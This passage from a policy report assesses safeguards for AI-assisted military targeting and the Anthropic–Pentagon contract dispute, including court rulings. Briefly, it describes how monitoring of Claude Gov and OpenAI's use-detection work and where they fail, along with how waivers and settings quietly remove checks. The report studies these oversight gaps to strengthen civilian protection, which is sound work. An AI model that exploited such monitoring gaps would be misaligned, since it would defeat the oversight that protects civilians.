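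This gap should be fairly easy to close. Whitworth's agency already puts a standard label on intelligence products made with AI. If staff copied that label into the strike log, investigators would at least know which strikes to compare.

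## Which safeguards hold when the organisation wants fewer constraints?

A label in the strike log showing which strikes used AI would be easy to add, but the office that added it could quietly drop it a year later. Most proposed safeguards have this weakness. Pentagon officials let their civilian protection programme decline in 2025 without any order abolishing it, and outsiders know the details mainly because the department's inspector general publishes reports. It therefore makes sense to ask who can remove each safeguard and whether anyone outside would notice.

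| Safeguard | Who can switch it off | Would outsiders notice? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a range with each estimate | Whoever controls the display | No | More strikes go to a higher authority |
| Asking for the user's estimate first | Whoever controls the display | No | A few minutes per target |
| Logging changed thresholds and overrides | System administrators | Only if someone outside holds a copy | Almost none before a strike |
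| Blocking old inputs | Any officer who can sign a waiver | Only if someone reports the waivers | Delay while staff get new images |
| Separating estimators from requesters | The commander above both teams | Rarely | Extra staff and slower approval |
| Independent legal advisers | Whoever appoints them | If the dismissal is public | Some missed targets |
| Comparing estimates with outcomes | Whoever pays for it | If publication stops | Investigators, mostly after the strike |
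| A pause after grave harm | Whoever judges the harm | Only if an outsider can trigger it | Fewer or slower strikes |

### Changes to the tool

Showing an estimate as a range lets the commander see how wrong it might be. In the earlier invented example of 100 buildings, the 50 strikes estimated to harm two people each would harm 3.6 on average, with a one in five chance of harming ten. A commander who saw those figures might well ask for another look. But a casualty cut-off needs a single number, and a range gives staff several to choose from. If the cut-off were five, using the average would allow all 50 strikes. Using the top of the range would block them all, including the 40 that would harm only two people each. Someone has to decide in advance which number counts, or staff under pressure will use the lowest. No one can produce a reliable range for American strikes until the Pentagon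 compares its estimates with outcomes.

Asking users for their own estimate first has more evidence behind it, from the research on independent checks that the West Point study cited. It adds a modest amount of work. If the step took five minutes per target, 400 targets a day would need about 33 hours, or a little over four analysts on eight-hour shifts. However, a user in a hurry can enter any number without making an estimate.

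A log lets a successor find a change that would otherwise stay hidden, though it prevents nothing by itself. It should record every changed threshold, dismissed alert and override, with a name, a time and a reason. Its value also depends on who can read it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a monitoring system that records risk scores for prompts in Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's language model for national security users. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the system cannot block anything. If officials ignored a run of high scores, nobody outside would know. Automatically sending a copy of such logs to an inspector general would largely solve this, although logs that list targets would need strong protection.

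Software can also block the processing of a target whose imagery is more than 90 days old. In the run-up to the Minab strike, the target database reportedly only displayed warnings, and commanders bypassed them. A block is harder to ignore, but staff can get past it by attaching a new picture that nobody studies. Some waivers are also necessary, because cloud can hide a town for weeks, and the strictness of the block then depends on the officer who signs them.

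All of these features would normally be settings or departmental rules, and the Pentagon now has a board that can waive such rules. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, set up the monthly "Barrier Removal Board" in its January 2026 AI strategy and gave it the power to waive any requirement not in statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and in it Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells staff that moving too slowly is a greater danger than deploying AI with "imperfect alignment". Offices must measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and what it does for the mission. Usage and mission impact will largely determine future funding. The strategy names no measure of civilian harm, so a feature that makes an officer stop for five minutes would look like a defect under these measures.

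Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A test result applies only to the version tested. If checking a model's estimates takes hundreds of strikes and months of ground investigation, the military may have replaced the model before the results are ready. Running each new model on past cases with known outcomes is probably the only check fast enough for that schedule.

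### People who can say no

At Hawija, the targeteers who estimated the harm also had to make the target "executable". A separate team could make the estimate, report to a different superior and be promoted for accuracy, whether or not the strike went ahead. That should weaken the incentive to rework a number until it passes, though by how much is uncertain. But one commander usually oversees both teams and can easily undo the arrangement by merging them or leaving the estimators with too few people to keep up.

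Legal advisers have at least one documented success, though it is a debatable one. By Peter Gersten's account, a CENTCOM lawyer stopped the strike on Mullah Omar, and Omar escaped as a result. An adviser needs protection from the people who want the strike. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Congress and the press noticed at once, but they would probably not hear about a lawyer whom a commander stopped inviting to meetings.

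The Pentagon never properly established a routine comparison of estimates with outcomes, so nobody has had to remove that safeguard. The legal scholar Margulies proposes a remedy from administrative law. Before changing a targeting policy, a defence ministry would write a "civilian impact statement" predicting the effect, explain its choice, and invite comments from other agencies and outside groups. Later it would compare its record with the best it had achieved before. To raise a cut-off from one to five, for example, officials would have to write down how many more deaths they expected. None of this would take time in the minutes before a strike. Secrecy makes the proposal difficult to carry out, because outside groups can hardly comment on rules they are not allowed to read.

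The last internal safeguard is to pause use of the tool. Hudson takes the idea from software companies that stop releasing new features when a service fails too often. He wants Congress to require three things after credible evidence of grave civilian harm: a temporary suspension of the tool in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public account of the tool's role. The ICRC has likewise recommended that militaries re-test or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or lawfulness.

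How much a pause disrupts operations depends on what counts as "comparable". Suspending Maven entirely for a week in Iran, at 400 targets a day, would have delayed about 2,800 targets or sent staff back to slower methods. A narrower pause could have covered only buildings whose records nobody had checked within the past year. That would have addressed the suspected cause at Minab and left most missile launchers and ships on the list.

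The word "credible" is a bigger problem. The military already rejects many true reports of civilian deaths, and under this rule an official who accepted one would also halt a colleague's operations. The rule could therefore lead to fewer acknowledged deaths without saving anyone. The rule would work better if an inspector general could order the pause on outside evidence.

### What the law already requires

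Some of these measures may not be optional. Lawyers discussing AI have mostly applied the Protocol's duty of feasible verification to the person at the screen, asking how much time and knowledge the operator has. Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage at which a mistake could put a civilian on the list:

1. deciding which classes of people or objects are lawful targets;
2. choosing a method for sorting individuals into those classes, such as an AI tool or human analysts;
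3. choosing the features that count as evidence, such as a uniform or a pattern of phone calls;
4. sorting the individuals;
5. finding and identifying the chosen person, which again requires a method and a set of features.

Soldiers who meet someone on a battlefield usually need to check either whether the person belongs to the enemy force or whether this is the particular person they are looking for, but not both. Both checks are needed when a tool builds a list of people from data and then tracks them, and Wolf notes that current targeting procedures do not separate the two.

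His argument rests mainly on the purpose of the rule. Suppose officers carefully establish that a factory is a military target, then order the attack from so high up that the pilot cannot tell it from civilian factories nearby. If the duty ended with the first decision, careless identification during the attack could lawfully undo their work. Legal writers already apply the duty to mistakes of this kind, such as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, which the attackers mistook for another building. It would be odd to exclude mistakes caused by a badly chosen data feature when those caused by a bad map are covered.

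The weakest point is the rule's wording, which applies to people who plan or decide upon an attack. An engineer who selected training data two years before a war was not obviously doing either. Margulies proposes relying on another part of the same article, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians. He reads it as a duty on the whole state at all times, which would cover procurement, training and the supply of good intelligence. But he concedes that it requires only good faith, a relaxed standard.

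The word "feasible" limits both arguments because it lets a state take military disadvantages into account. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs those disadvantages. For example, raising a tool's minimum score might remove 60 civilians from a list along with 100 real fighters. The state would struggle to defend the lower score if the fighters are lookouts, but might succeed if they are about to launch rockets at a city. The duty is permanent, but the state makes this assessment itself, usually in secret, so outsiders can rarely check whether it complies.

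The same gap affects responsibility after a mistake. Margulies points out that a planner who relies on reasonably available information does not break the law, even if better logistics or intelligence work elsewhere would have prevented the error. With an AI tool, the error may have passed through a data clerk, a developer, the officer who set the threshold and the commander who approved the strike, each of whom acted reasonably on what the others supplied. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use, but that seldom leads to more than an apology or a payment.

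Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be criminally liable for failing to do what they could to prevent war crimes by subordinates if they knew, or had information from which they should have known, that the crimes were going to be committed. An honest mistake about a target is generally not a war crime, so the doctrine would apply to few of the cases described here. It may also lead some commanders to prefer a tool that gives no warnings, because a logged warning helps to prove what they knew. This is a good reason for someone other than the user to decide which alerts a tool must have.

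### Congress, courts and treaties

Legislation holds better than any safeguard inside the department, because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute and repeal requires a vote. It does not guarantee compliance, as the Center of Excellence's reduction to nine employees shows. But the inspector general could measure the department against the law, and the Pentagon had to ask Congress openly to repeal it.

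In 2026 Congress began to consider rules for military AI in the annual defence bill. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the Senate committee's approval in July. Human authority is a sensible minimum, but people approved the strikes at Hawija, Mosul and Minab. The House committee's version deals more directly with decision aids. It would require the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that influence target development, weapon choice and recommendations to attack, but the Pentagon writes that policy itself. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, found important gaps in the protection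 these moves offered civilians. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to put robust limits in the bill.

A modest reporting duty might achieve more than a general principle. Congress could ask for the number of threshold changes, waivers and overrides each quarter, with a classified annex for details. This would take a few days of staff work, and a missing report would be noticeable.

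American courts have generally declined to judge individual strikes, which they leave to the president and Congress. They have been more useful in forcing disclosure. The 2017 strike rules and the file on the van at Barisha both became public because news organisations or campaigners sued. Lawsuits are slow, but they are one of the few ways outsiders can learn that a limit has changed.

International agreements have so far done little to constrain decision aids. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It covers decision aids as well as weapons, and calls for testing, training against automation bias, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is not binding, and the audits it describes are for a state's own defence personnel, so a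 government could ignore it without outsiders finding out. The UN talks on autonomous weapons could produce binding rules, but they work by consensus and concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Decision aids by definition leave the last step to a person, as Wolf notes, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a tool like Lavender.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

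Suppliers can also write limits into their contracts. Anthropic did, and the Pentagon's response is unusually well documented because both sides had to file their documents in court.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. The January strategy then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

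Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it.

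Amodei refused on 26 February. In the *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he argued that fully autonomous weapons could not yet be trusted to exercise the judgement of professional troops. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced the designation.

The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company had asked for a role in approving operations. He later explained that its leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei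 (2026) wrote that no private company should take part in operational decisions. He had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation the executive had asked about.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence for the government's claim that Anthropic could access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and noted that the government had backed away from the claim. On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech, and set aside a designation made under a law about sabotage by adversaries.

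The federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a broader 2018 law, by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The dissenting judge replied that Congress had not meant the law to cover a supplier that openly enforced its terms, and warned that the next supplier would face the same threat. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,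 thought the full court would probably grant it.

The Pentagon's concern about depending on a supplier is reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty, and commanders do need to know that a tool will keep working. That justifies choosing another supplier, which the California court said the Pentagon was free to do, but it is a weaker justification for punishing the first one.

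The contract's more basic flaw as a safeguard was that Anthropic could neither enforce the limits technically nor see how the department used its model, so a breach might never have come to light. However, the Pentagon could remove the limits only by dropping Anthropic as a supplier, which it could not do secretly.

Neither limit would have done much about the problems in the preceding chapters. They allowed Claude to rank targets, estimate casualties or summarise a file as long as a person approved the strike. According to one press account, Claude was suggesting targets in Iran the day after Trump's order.

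OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows use for all lawful purposes but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI says the contract locks in the rules as they stood when it signed, but Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude that the published wording does not do this.

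OpenAI's technical checks look stronger than its wording. It runs the model on cloud servers, operates its own software for detecting forbidden uses, and involves staff with security clearances. It would therefore be more likely than Anthropic to notice a breach, although cleared staff could not tell the public about it. These checks also give OpenAI more ongoing control over the service than Anthropic had over a deployed copy of Claude. If the appeals court's reasoning stands, the Pentagon could presumably call that control a supply chain risk too.

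### The commanders' objection

Many officers would reject fixed limits no matter who imposed them. Gersten objected that a number cannot account for the confusion of war, and Hegseth extended the objection to software companies by complaining about vetoes. A rule written in peacetime may forbid a strike that would have saved a village. Commanders answer for the result, so they want the authority to depart from the rule.

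Most of these safeguards still leave the decision with the commander. Margulies bases his benchmarks on good practice and treats numbers as only one possible indicator. An officer could approve a strike based on old imagery or above the cut-off, but would have to sign for it and give a reason. Feasibility also depends on circumstances, so the law already requires less of a platoon under fire than of a headquarters with a month to prepare.

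The objection that casualty cut-offs are too rigid is also weaker when AI tools are used, because the tools have fixed limits of their own. A minimum score of 80 percent is as rigid as any casualty cut-off, and the commander may not know that it exists or who chose it. Showing the commander that number and recording each change to it would return some judgement to the commander, who has to answer for the strike.

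The objection still holds in emergencies. Troops under attack cannot wait for a second estimate or a lawyer, so any workable rule needs an exemption for them. Talon Anvil reportedly used the self-defence exemption for the vast majority of its strikes. A military could publish the percentage of strikes that use the exemption without revealing any targets, and a figure of 80 or 90 percent would prompt questions.
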